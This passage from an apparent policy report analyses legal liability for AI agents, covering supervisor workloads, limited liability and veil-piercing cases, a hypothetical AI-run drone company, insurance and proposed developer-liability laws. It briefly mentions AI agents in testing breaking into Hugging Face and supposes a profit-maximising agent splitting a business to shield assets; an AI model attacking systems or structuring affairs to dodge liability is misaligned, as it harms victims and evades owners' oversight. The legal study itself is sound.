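- **Time** to examine its decisions before they do harm.
- **Records** of what the agent did, what warnings the person saw and how they responded.

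Records can protect a supervisor as well as incriminate one. If a supervisor asked for fewer agents and an executive refused, a record of the exchange would help shift the blame to the executive.

Time is the easiest of the four to calculate. Suppose one supervisor oversees 1,000 agents for an eight-hour day, or 480 minutes, without a break.

| Decisions per agent per day | Total decisions | Minutes per decision |
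|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.48 (29 seconds) |
| 20 | 20,000 | 0.024 (1.4 seconds) |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.005 (0.3 seconds) |

During the Hugging Face break-in, an observer who never slept would have had about ten seconds at most for each of the 17,000 actions.

If a proper check takes five minutes, the supervisor can make 96 a day, which is less than 0.5% of 20,000 decisions. If the supervisor picks decisions at random, the chance of checking one particular disastrous decision is also below 0.5%. Repeated errors are much easier to catch. If a shared defect spoils 1% of all decisions in a recognisable way, the supervisor has about a 62% chance of finding an example on the first day and almost 95% within three days. It could therefore be fair to blame the supervisor for overlooking such a defect for a month, but not for missing one bad order.

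The firm could instead program the agents to refer one decision in 200 to the supervisor, who would then have 4.8 minutes for each. This is more sensible, but whoever writes the referral rule also determines which decisions the supervisor never sees.

Park could not inspect every Acme warehouse himself, but he could replace managers, pay for cleaning or close a building. The executive who sets the number of agents per supervisor has similar power. A supervisor who cannot reduce that number or switch the agents off is close to powerless in the court's sense. The responsible-officer doctrine, applied carefully, would therefore place responsibility on the executive.

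Managers still need to know which steps count as reasonable. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reports that no respondent to the Mills Review wanted to change the regime's model of accountability, but that the review supported clearer guidance on "reasonable steps". The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice in October. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complained that these findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

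### Whether good people would refuse the job

Strict personal duties may drive away the people best able to do the work. A careful engineer might reasonably turn down a job that carried the blame for 20,000 decisions a day, leaving it to somebody more reckless or desperate.

Experience with the Senior Managers Regime gives this objection some support. Most firms told the PRA that the regime had not stopped them from recruiting people with the skills they needed. Some stakeholders reported difficulty attracting people from IT and digital services, though those skills were in high demand anyway. The PRA had too little data to say whether the regime discouraged outsiders. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that several firms later said the regime deters foreign candidates, particularly Americans. The government plans to halve the regime's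 administrative burden but keep individual accountability.

The problem may be worse for AI agents than this experience suggests. Senior bankers are well paid, regulators have rarely punished them, and the regime requires only reasonable steps. Parliament originally planned to make senior managers prove they had taken such steps, but the government dropped the idea before it took effect.

Kanojia, in *Fiduciary Black Boxes*, proposes a similar reversal for company directors. If an AI agent committed a breach for which a human officer would be liable, courts would presume that the directors were negligent unless they could show proper controls, risk analysis and procedures for escalating problems. Kanojia argues that an outsider can rarely prove what went wrong inside an opaque model. This is a good reason to make the firm produce its records, but a weaker one for presuming that a particular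 person is at fault, especially someone who joined the board after the agent was running.

A firm could also respond to strict duties by hiring someone mainly to take the blame. The single human member of a Delaware AI company might be in that position, named on the documents but with little say in what the agents do.

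## Limited liability and when courts set it aside

People who run a company can be held personally liable as officers, but limited liability usually protects people who only own it, as it protected Ann and Ben when their bakery poisoned the wedding guests. Anyone can operate an AI agent through a company, and the same protection then applies to harm the agent causes.

The rule covers only the company's debts. If Ann carelessly drives the bakery's van into a cyclist, the cyclist can sue her as well as the company, because she committed the wrong herself.

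### The case for limited liability

One of the main reasons for limited liability, according to *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (Thompson, 1991), is that it encourages cautious people to invest. Suppose a retired teacher can buy 1% of a new brewery for £1,000. If the owners had to pay all the brewery's debts, she would be risking her house for that share, and she might refuse even if the brewery was a good investment.

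Another reason for limited liability is that it makes shares easy to trade. Without it, creditors would pursue whichever shareholders could pay, so the teacher's risk would depend on how rich the others were. She would have to check their wealth, and check again whenever somebody sold a share. With limited liability, she can ignore the other owners, buy small stakes in many companies and leave the managers to run them.

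The rule disadvantages lenders, but they can protect themselves. A bank can charge the brewery a higher interest rate, ask for collateral or refuse to lend.

### Victims who never agreed to the risk

A pedestrian hit by the brewery's lorry never had the chance to bargain. Lawyers call a civil wrong such as negligence a tort. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Hansmann and Kraakman argued that there may be no persuasive reason to keep limited liability for torts. A company that does not pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to spend too little on safety. Businesses that do more harm than good can also be profitable for their owners, so people will start too many of them.

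They pointed to firms that had reorganised to avoid claims. Tobacco and hazardous waste companies had put dangerous activities into separate subsidiaries. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil. Another study had found that small firms formed unusually fast in hazardous industries between 1967 and 1980, although it did not report how many were subsidiaries of larger firms.

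Hansmann and Kraakman proposed that shareholders should pay a company's unpaid tort damages in proportion to their holdings. If the brewery owed £10 million more than it had, the teacher would owe £100,000, however rich or poor the other shareholders were. This largely answers the point about tradable shares, but she could still lose a hundred times what she invested. Hansmann and Kraakman expected companies to respond by buying more insurance. Janet Cooper Alexander objected that courts would struggle to collect from shareholders scattered across many states. Joseph Grundfest objected that the capital markets would defeat the scheme.

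California had a similar rule from 1849 to 1931, which made shareholders liable for their proportion of all a company's debts, not only those from torts. But Thompson reports that it is uncertain how often creditors used the rule, so California's experience cannot settle the argument.

### Three leading cases

In 1892 Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, sold his business to a new company whose seven members, the legal minimum, were Salomon, his wife and five of their children. He held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares. The company also owed him £10,000 in secured debt, which ranked ahead of its suppliers' claims. The company soon failed, leaving nothing for the suppliers, and the lower courts held Salomon responsible for its debts. The House of Lords reversed those rulings in 1897. The company had met the statute's requirements, and it did not matter that one man owned nearly all of it.

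Unlike Salomon's suppliers, John Walkovszky had not chosen to deal with the company whose taxi ran him down in New York. It was one of ten companies in which William Carlton held shares. Each owned two cabs and carried only the $10,000 of insurance the law required. Walkovszky alleged that the ten companies shared their finances, supplies, repairs, staff and garages, and so were really one business.

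In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), New York's highest court held that dividing a taxi fleet among ten companies with minimum insurance was not enough to make Carlton, their owner, personally liable. Proof that the companies were one business might let Walkovszky reach the assets of the other nine, but to reach Carlton's, he had to show that Carlton was running the taxis as a personal business and using the companies as a front. The majority thought that if the minimum insurance was too low, the legislature should raise it. Judge Kenneth Keating dissented because Carlton had deliberately given the companies too little capital to meet claims that a taxi fleet was bound to face. Walkovszky then rewrote his complaint, and the courts allowed the new version to proceed.

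Hansmann and Kraakman use a small taxi company to explain why an owner might divide a fleet this way. Each new cab is an asset that victims of the company's other cabs can claim. If a cab is worth $5,000, a company with 20 cabs has $100,000 to lose in one bad accident, but a company with two has only $10,000.

*Prest v Petrodel Resources* (2013) was a divorce case. Michael Prest, an oil trader, controlled companies that owned houses in London, and his former wife Yasmin wanted seven of the houses as part of a £17.5 million award. The UK Supreme Court refused to set aside the separation between Prest and his companies. In the leading judgment, Lord Sumption said that courts should do so only when someone deliberately uses a company to evade a legal duty they already have. Prest had put the houses into the companies long before the marriage broke down. Yasmin still got the houses, because the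 court inferred that Prest had provided the money for them and that the companies held them on trust for him.

### The usual grounds

Lawyers call it piercing the corporate veil when a court makes owners pay a company's debts despite limited liability. American courts do this more freely than the test in *Prest* would allow. They usually look for several of the following:

- **Control.** The owner ran the company like a department and left it no decisions of its own.
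- **Mixed funds.** The owner paid personal bills from the company's account or took its money at will.
- **Too little capital.** The company never had enough money for the debts its business was likely to create.
- **Fraud.** The owner misled a creditor, for example about the company's assets or about who would pay.

Control alone is rarely enough for a court to set limited liability aside, since a sole owner always has a good deal of it. It is hard to predict how much weight courts will give the other grounds. Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, complained in 1926 that the law of parent companies and subsidiaries was "enveloped in the mists of metaphor". In *Abolishing LLC Veil Piercing*, Stephen Bainbridge argues that the vague standards raise costs for small businesses and that nobody has shown that piercing serves good policy.

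### How often courts pierce the veil

Thompson collected American decisions on piercing the corporate veil up to 1985 from the legal database Westlaw. For each one, he recorded who owned the company, what kind of claim it faced and what the court decided.

| Cases in Thompson's study | Number | Veil pierced |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,583 | 40% |
| Contract claims | 779 | 42% |
| Tort claims | 226 | 31% |
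| One individual shareholder | 276 | 50% |
| Private company with more than three individual shareholders | 263 | 35% |
| Public company | 9 | 0% |

Tort claims did worse than contract claims, which surprised lawyers because tort victims have the better argument for piercing. This is partly because courts nearly always pierce when they find that an owner misled somebody, which happens more often in contract cases. But contract claims still did better when Thompson left out the cases with such a finding.

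Oh (2010), in *Veil-Piercing*, found that tort claims succeeded somewhat more often than contract claims, the opposite of Thompson's result. He searched decisions up to 2006 with broader terms and found 2,908 cases, of which courts pierced the veil in 48.5%. Fraud claims, which Oh counted separately and Thompson had sorted into contract, tort and other categories, succeeded most often. Oh also left out cases that ended before trial and several kinds of claim that he thought courts confuse with piercing, so the two studies did not count quite the same thing. Both found that courts pierce more often against individuals than against parent companies, and neither found a public company whose shareholders had to pay.

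British courts seem more reluctant to set limited liability aside. Dignam and Oh (2018), in *Disregarding the Salomon Principle*, examined 213 cases from 1885 to 2014 and found that courts did so at a low rate overall, though again at a higher rate for torts than for contracts.

None of these figures measures the chance that an injured person can make an owner pay. Suppose 100 people have unpaid claims against companies. Sixty have weak arguments for piercing and never sue. Thirty have strong arguments, so the owners settle. The other ten go to judgment because either side might win, and five succeed. The success rate in court is 50%, but it leaves out the other 90 people. Even if judges became much stricter, the rate might stay the same, because people would change which cases they bring and settle. The comparison between torts and contracts has the same problem, especially because tort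 cases appear to settle more often.

Boyd and Hoffman (2010), in *Disputing Limited Liability*, tried to reduce this bias by starting from complaints. They followed 690 cases filed in American federal courts between 2000 and 2005, about two-thirds of which settled. Companies with few employees were more likely to lose rulings on piercing. Boyd and Hoffman found very little that a defendant could do for protection, "apart from being very big". Their method still misses people who never sued and cases that stayed in state courts.

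Counting results also does not show whether the courts were right. *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil?* (Gevurtz, 2025) examined more than 300 recent decisions that upheld piercing. In about three-quarters, the court could reasonably have found that the owner had deceived creditors or improperly taken the company's assets. This suggests that piercing is less arbitrary than its critics say. But the study covered only successful claims, so it cannot show how many deserving claimants lost.

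### Ways around the veil

A claimant may not need to pierce the veil if the owner also did something wrong. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers said a copper mine had polluted their water. They sued both the Zambian company that ran the mine and Vedanta, its British parent. The UK Supreme Court let the case go ahead in England because Vedanta had arguably owed the villagers its own duty of care.

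Such a duty depends on how far the parent took over, supervised or advised on running the mine. Vedanta had said in published reports that it set environmental standards for the whole group and trained and monitored its subsidiaries to make sure they followed them. The court added that a parent might be liable if it claimed to supervise a subsidiary in this way but did not. The villagers' claims settled before trial, so no court decided whether Vedanta had been careless.

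Legislatures can also make owners liable by statute. Wisconsin once made shareholders responsible for employees' unpaid wages. American bank shareholders used to face "double liability", meaning they could lose their investment and then owe roughly the same amount again. In *Anderson v. Abbott* (1944), the US Supreme Court applied that rule to the shareholders of a company that owned banks, who apparently numbered several thousand. Courts can therefore hold many small investors liable, at least for a limited sum, if a statute requires it.

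American securities law makes anyone who controls a wrongdoer liable too, unless the controlling person acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. Courts have often required brokerage firms that rely on this defence to show that they properly supervised their staff.

### The Texas two-step

Limited liability normally protects owners best when they separate a dangerous business from their other assets before anyone is hurt. In the "Texas two-step", a company tries to do this after people have been hurt. It uses a Texas law to divide itself in two, giving most of the assets to one new company and the lawsuits to the other. The company with the lawsuits then files for bankruptcy, which halts the suits while it negotiates a settlement.

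Johnson & Johnson tried this in 2021, when it faced tens of thousands of claims that its talcum powder had caused cancer. It put the claims into a company called LTL Management, which then filed for bankruptcy. Courts can undo a transfer that leaves creditors with claims against a company that can't pay them, so Johnson & Johnson also promised LTL funding worth about $60 billion. In 2023 a federal appeals court dismissed the bankruptcy because, with that funding, LTL was not in financial distress. A bankruptcy judge dismissed a second attempt the same year, and another judge rejected a third in 2025.

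The two-step has worked better for other companies. Georgia-Pacific, a maker of paper and building products, moved its asbestos claims into a company called Bestwall in 2017. In 2025 a different federal appeals court let Bestwall stay in bankruptcy, although claimants argued that it could pay them in full. Even an unsuccessful two-step can delay claims for years, and some claimants are dying of cancer.

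### A company run by an AI agent

Suppose Dana sets up a company called Skylark with $50,000 and installs an AI agent to run a drone delivery business. Dana tells the agent to make as much money as it legally can, and afterwards only collects the profits. A drone then falls on a pedestrian, causing $1 million in losses.

Skylark would probably be a limited liability company (LLC), which is a more flexible form than a corporation. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (Rhee, 2025) explains that American law requires a corporation's managers to be human but lets other legal persons manage an LLC. An AI agent is not a legal person, so Dana would formally be the manager while the agent made the decisions. Courts routinely pierce the veil of LLCs as well as corporations, so the pedestrian could argue the usual grounds for doing so.

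The pedestrian would find it hard to prove that personal and company money were mixed, because the agent can record every payment and write minutes of every decision with almost no effort. Courts treat messy records as a sign that an owner failed to keep the two separate, but perfect records kept by software are weak evidence of how the owner behaved. The pedestrian would have a better case if Dana had let the agent pay Skylark's bills with a personal credit card.

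Fraud does not apply either, because nobody deceived the pedestrian. A supplier might have a stronger claim if the agent had falsely promised that Dana would cover Skylark's debts. But under a 1989 Texas statute, for example, a contract creditor who alleged fraud had to show that the owner had caused the company to be used for actual fraud, mainly for the owner's personal benefit. Dana might reply that the agent had made the false promise on its own.

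The pedestrian's best argument is probably that Skylark had too little capital. A court can compare Skylark's $50,000 with the damage that falling drones are likely to do, without knowing who made which decision. But Thompson found this ground in only 12 tort cases, and *Walkovszky* suggests that a court might accept a small sum if Skylark had all the insurance the law required. An agent told to maximise profit might also discover Carlton's method and divide the drones among ten companies, in which case Dana would benefit from a structure that no human had planned.

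### Control by an owner who looks away

It is unclear whether Dana controls Skylark, because control could mean giving orders or only having the power to give them. Dana has given only one order but has complete power to give more, and could change the agent's goal or switch it off at any time. But Salomon had the same kind of power over his company, and if that power alone were enough for courts to hold an owner liable, no one-owner company would have limited liability.

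A court could instead count choosing the agent and setting its goal and limits as control. This makes more sense for an AI agent than for a human manager, who might refuse a dangerous instruction and can be personally liable for following it. But Dana's instruction explains only part of what the agent did, because the developer's training also shaped its behaviour.

Courts have usually looked for active interference by the owner before setting limited liability aside. Cardozo wrote that a parent company could be liable if its "interference" in a subsidiary was obtrusive enough. Thompson found only six cases in which the court described the owner as a passive shareholder, and the owner escaped liability in five of them. A passive owner used to need a human manager, who could be sued and might object to running a dangerous business. If an AI agent runs the company, a sole owner can be passive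 without a human manager.

This gives owners a reason not to supervise. Suppose regular checks by Dana would cut the yearly chance of a $1 million accident from 4% to 2%. Suppose also that courts always pierce the veil against owners who supervise and never against those who don't, and that Dana could afford to pay.

- Without supervision, Dana's expected loss is 4% of the $50,000 in the company, or $2,000 a year.
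- With supervision, it is 2% of $1 million, or $20,000 a year.

Supervision would halve the chance of an accident but make Dana's expected loss ten times as large. Even if courts pierced the veil against only 40% of supervising owners, Dana's expected loss would be $8,600.

Real courts draw finer distinctions. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court said that a parent company can monitor a subsidiary's performance, supervise its budget and set general policies without becoming liable for its pollution. Dana could probably read monthly reports without taking on liability. But the checks that would prevent accidents, such as approving flight routes or grounding a faulty drone, look much more like running the business. *Vedanta* creates a similar problem, because a parent that had published no standards and done no monitoring would have been harder to sue.

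Chesterman objects to AI personhood partly because it would let developers disclaim control of their systems, and Kanojia calls it a "liability sink". Skylark shows that an owner can get much the same result with an ordinary company.

The pedestrian could avoid the question of control by arguing that Dana was personally careless in launching the drones and leaving them unattended. Limited liability would be no defence, as with Ann and the van. Dana might answer that Skylark was the operator and that an owner has no general duty to supervise a company's business. The pedestrian's argument is stronger because Dana also manages Skylark, but the pedestrian would still have to prove what a careful person would have done.

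A better rule would make supervision a defence, as securities law does for people who control a wrongdoer. Dana would keep limited liability by showing that the agent had sensible limits, that someone checked its work and that someone could stop it in time. Legislators could write this into any law that allows AI-run companies, and Delaware's draft bill already has liability exceptions. The rule should not apply to someone like the retired teacher, whose 1% share is too small to let them supervise an agent.

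Kanojia would keep shareholders' limited liability and place the duty on directors, since limited liability was never meant to excuse directors from overseeing the technology they choose. That would work for Skylark as long as Dana both owned and managed it. But Dana could name a friend as manager and keep the password that switches the agent off, so the duty should also fall on whoever holds the password.

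## Entities too poor to pay: capital, insurance and developer liability

Even if a court held Dana liable for the injury that Skylark's drone caused, Dana might not have $1 million. Lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof if it is too poor to pay for the harm it may cause. Its victims go uncompensated, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful.

### How a lack of assets weakens the incentive

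The economist Steven Shavell analysed the effect in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a company uses an AI agent to run a chemical store, and each year there is a 2% chance of an accident that does $50 million of harm. Better monitoring would cost $300,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.5%. That would save society an average of $750,000 a year (1.5% of $50 million), so the monitoring is well worth buying.

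But a company with only $5 million cannot lose more than that. Monitoring saves it $75,000 (1.5% of $5 million), so it does better by taking the risk.

| Assets the company could lose | Yearly saving from monitoring | Does monitoring pay for the company? |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $75,000 | No |
| $20 million | $300,000 | It breaks even |
| $25 million | $375,000 | Yes |
| $50 million | $750,000 | Yes |

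The company therefore needs a little more than $20 million at stake, not the full $50 million, before it chooses to monitor.

These figures assume strict liability. If the company were liable only for negligence, it would owe nothing as long as it monitored, so assets of just over $15 million would give it enough reason to do so. A company with $5 million would still not monitor.

The company may also stay in a business that it ought to leave. Suppose the store earns $400,000 a year before safety and accident costs. Even with monitoring, those costs total $550,000 a year ($300,000 for monitoring and $250,000 in expected harm), so the store should close. But without monitoring, the company expects to pay only $100,000 a year in damages, which leaves it a profit of $300,000.

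Real companies have other reasons to be careful, such as their reputation and the profits they would lose by going bankrupt. These reasons are weaker for a company set up to run one AI agent for a month.

### Evidence that companies respond

Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins looked for signs of the problem in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), the study of small firms that Hansmann and Kraakman relied on. They compared American industries by how much workers were exposed to carcinogens. Cancer takes years to appear, so a small firm can pay out its profits and close before anyone sues. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small companies in the economy by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. But small firms can multiply for many other reasons, and the study did not measure whether they were less careful.

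Pat Akey and Ian Appel came closer to measuring care in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021). Before the 1998 *Bestfoods* decision, some federal appeals courts had made parent companies pay for their subsidiaries' pollution more readily than others. *Bestfoods* set one standard for the whole country, which gave parents more protection in some regions and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel compared factories in the two groups before and after the decision, and found that subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% where parents gained protection. The increase seemed to come from lower spending on pollution control rather than higher production.

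This is good evidence that liability affects care, because a court made the change, not the companies. The effect is much smaller than the all-or-nothing choice in Shavell's model. That makes sense, since environmental regulators could still penalise the factories and most subsidiaries were not close to insolvency.

### Making owners pay more

One remedy is to give the owners more to lose. From 1863 until the 1930s, shareholders of American national banks faced double liability, and many states had the same rule for their own banks. *Double Liability of Bank Shareholders* (Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller, 1992) concludes that the system worked fairly well, although receivers of failed national banks collected only about half of what they demanded from shareholders. *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Richard Grossman, 2001) finds that banks under the rule took fewer risks than banks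 without it in normal times, but not when financial distress was widespread. Presumably, many shareholders could not pay during a general crisis. Legislators abandoned the rule after the bank failures of the Depression, when federal deposit insurance replaced it as protection for depositors.

California went further, making shareholders pay their proportion of all a company's debts until 1931. If unlimited liability had seriously discouraged investors, share prices should have risen when the state abolished it. *Share Price Changes and the Arrival of Limited Liability in California* (Mark Weinstein, 2003) reports no such rise. Either investors did not mind the rule much or they did not expect creditors to enforce it. This is evidence against the claim that investment would collapse under unlimited liability, but not evidence that the rule made companies safer.

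Both rules depended on shareholders having money. They would do little about an AI agent whose only owner was another empty company.

### Insurance and proof of ability to pay

Another remedy is to require anyone who does something dangerous to show in advance that they can pay. Britain has made drivers insure against injuring other people since 1930, and most American states now have a similar rule. Compulsory insurance gets many more victims paid, but around one American driver in seven still has none. Insurance can also make drivers less careful, because the insurer pays for the accident. In a study of American states from 1970 to 1998, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) found that wider insurance cover led to more road deaths.

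Insurance encourages care if the insurer charges careless customers more. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011), examines leaks from underground fuel tanks. A state fund in Michigan had covered clean-up costs without charging more for old or badly built tanks. After the state closed the fund and owners had to buy private insurance, leaks fell by more than 20%.

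Texas oil and gas producers had to post a bond, a financial guarantee that the state can draw on if a producer fails to clean up. Judson Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that the requirement almost immediately drove about 5% of producers out of business, mostly small firms that tended to have poor environmental records. Water contamination and other damage then fell sharply. A bond requirement for AI agents would probably also drive out small operators. That would be a benefit if those operators were profitable only because somebody else bore the risk.

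Oil shipping is the closest of these examples to a fleet of AI companies, because shipowners often put each tanker into its own company, much as Carlton did with his taxis. Since 1975 an international convention has made the owner of a tanker strictly liable for oil spills, and larger tankers must carry a certificate proving they are insured. Victims can sue the insurer directly, without having to persuade a court to pierce the veil. A separate fund, paid for by companies that receive oil, covers some of the losses above the owner's limit.

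The number of large spills fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s. Double hulls and stricter port inspections account for much of the decline, so it is hard to say how much the insurance rule contributed. The rule clearly made payment more reliable, but only up to a limit. When the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the owner's insurance and the fund together came to about €172 million, while Spanish courts later put the losses at more than €1.5 billion.

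Nuclear power has the largest scheme of this kind. Each large American reactor must carry $500 million of private insurance from a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more, all the operators must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the operators' contributions have never been needed. The scheme gives every operator a reason to worry about the others' safety. But it caps what the operators owe, and Japan's government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about ten times the American total.

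### Why AI companies are a harder case

Chesterman argues that extending limited liability to AI would give owners even more reason to take risks at other people's expense. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank explains how this might happen in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Zucca treats legal personhood for AI as a grant of separate assets and limited liability, and considers when people would still have enough reason to take care under such a grant.

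An AI entity costs almost nothing to create, so an owner can easily divide a business among many of them. Suppose an owner has 100 agents and $25 million, and any one of the agents might cause the $50 million accident. If one company runs them all, it has $25 million to lose and pays for the monitoring. If each agent has its own company, an accident costs the owner only $250,000. Even with five agents in each company, an accident would cost $1.25 million and the other $23.75 million would be safe. A low capital requirement for each company, like the one in Delaware's draft bill, would not change this. A requirement of more than $20 million would restore the incentive to take care, but few small businesses could meet it.

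Insurance works by pooling risks that are mostly independent. If 1,000 AI companies each had an independent 1% chance every year of causing $1 million of harm, they would cause about ten accidents in an average year, and a joint fund of $20 million would run short less than once in 500 years. But if all the accidents came from a shared defect in the underlying model, with a 1% chance of appearing each year, the companies would all cause harm in the same year. The average yearly harm would still be $10 million, but a year with the defect would bring $1 billion of harm, and the fund could pay only 2% of it.

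The deployers cannot repair the model, so the developer's incentive matters most. According to Zucca, developers now bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause. Zucca compares this to a securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells the right to the repayments. Like the lender, the developer creates the risk and passes it on. The victims resemble the investors who hold the most protected claims, except that those investors could set a price for the risk.

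Lenders in a securitisation must usually keep at least 5% of the risk. If an AI developer had to cover 5% of the $980 million that the joint fund could not pay, it would owe $49 million. If extra testing cost $5 million a year and reduced the chance of the defect from 1% to 0.1%, it would save society $9 million a year on average but save the developer only $441,000. Zucca concludes that the developer would have to bear nearly all the loss that deployers cannot pay. If nobody can observe its safety work, the developer would have to bear all the harm its defects cause, presumably because customers will not pay more for safety they cannot see.

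A joint fund could also meet capital rules and still have almost no reason to prevent the worst accident. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years. Suppose the shared defect has only a 0.3% chance of appearing each year. The fund wouldn't have to hold capital for an event that rare, so it could meet the standard with about $20 million. Cutting the chance to 0.1% would save society $2 million a year, but it would save the fund only $40,000 and hardly change the capital it had to hold.

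Zucca thinks limited liability could work for AI entities under three conditions. Courts would add up liability across all the entities one person controls. Developers would be liable for harm from defects in their models and would hold capital to pay for it. Regulators would judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by solvency.

Adding up liability would have let Walkovszky claim against all ten of Carlton's taxi companies without proving that they were really one business. It would make splitting a business pointless for an honest owner, but a dishonest one could put the companies in friends' names, so courts would still have to work out who controlled them. It also would not help when agents belonging to 1,000 unrelated owners share a defect, and developer liability is essential in that situation. Zucca's argument is theoretical, and the size of the danger depends on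 how often defects cause harm across many agents at once, which nobody yet knows.

### Developer liability in current law

The European Union will soon move some way in this direction with its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. If an AI system's complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one when the claimant shows that it is likely. The maker of a defective component can also be liable. In the EU, the pedestrian hit by Skylark's drone might therefore be able to claim from the company that developed the AI, even if Skylark could not pay.

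Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damage to property and loss of data, not for purely financial losses. A developer can usually escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, which may be a strong defence when the model is unpredictable. The directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. If the liable company is insolvent, countries may, but need not, compensate victims from a public scheme.

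Hugging Face, for example, could not use the directive, because it is a company and because the agents that attacked it were still in testing. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with AI agents, including harm during testing.

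In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. According to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), this sets up disputes over who pays. Members of Congress have offered several answers. One is Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue the companies that develop AI (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

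The SAFE AI Act goes further and would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That would cover a case like the Hugging Face break-in much more directly than a law about defective products. The Act's sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published the text as a discussion draft on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also promises civil penalties and says that states could adopt stronger protections. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

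The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that, under the Act, a deployer may have to pay in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then try to recover the money from the developer. This helps the victim if the deployer is a bank or a hospital chain, but a small deployer might be unable to pay, and the right to recover money from an insolvent developer is worth very little. The Act would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, so developers could not simply use their contracts to push the losses onto customers.

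The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model state law that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. The institute's companion bill, published in July 2026, covers ordinary product liability and exempts the developer if somebody else has substantially altered the model. The Illinois General Assembly's bill *SB3444* (2026) would instead shield developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. In Shavell's terms, a careless developer with $50 billion would then have no more reason to prevent such a harm than one with no assets.

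Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability for developers might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The open-source concern is serious because a developer that gives a model away cannot charge its users for the risk. Even a very large developer would be judgment-proof if a disaster cost more than the company was worth, which is why Zucca wants developers to hold capital as well as bear liability.

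### What insurers will cover

Insurers could supply some of the missing money, but many are reluctant. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses to general business policies that exclude harm from generative AI. One insurer, W. R. Berkley, has drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professional firms. Since 2018, though, Munich Re has insured businesses against AI models that perform worse than promised, and some insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling similar policies in 2025. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) proposes four policies to help build a robust American market for AI insurance.

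Insurers are reluctant to cover AI agents partly because many agents can share the same defect. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said in 2025 that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not an AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. If a legislature made insurance compulsory before insurers were willing to sell it, it would in effect ban the agents.

The developers could instead insure one another. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) argues that existing liability law will not suffice, because courts are slow and most cases settle without an expert investigation of what went wrong. It proposes that leading AI companies own a mutual insurer, which would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pay for joint safety research. Kvist and Dattani have an interest in the subject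 because they co-founded a company that insures AI agents, but the nuclear industry offers some support for the idea. After Three Mile Island, American reactor operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer made membership of the institute a condition of cover.

A mutual insurer with a handful of developers as members could not spread a very large loss as widely as 1,000 independent companies could. Its main advantage would be that each developer would stand to lose money from the others' mistakes and have enough technical knowledge to spot them.

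## Compliance programmes, settlements and monitors

A company's own employees can often spot wrongdoing before an insurer or a prosecutor does. But a company that looks hard for crimes may find one that nobody else would have noticed, and be punished for it. American law therefore offers a lighter punishment to companies that police themselves, report what they find and cooperate with investigators. To police itself, a company needs a compliance programme, meaning internal rules, training, monitoring and reporting channels for preventing and detecting violations. The UK's failure-to-prevent offences also reward self-policing, because suitable procedures are a defence.

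### The Sentencing Guidelines

American federal courts have set fines under the Sentencing Guidelines for organisations since 1991. Under the current text, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), a judge first sets a base fine, which is normally the largest of the company's gain, the loss it caused at least recklessly, and a figure from a table of offences. The judge then calculates a culpability score, which starts at 5 points and determines the multiplier for the base fine.

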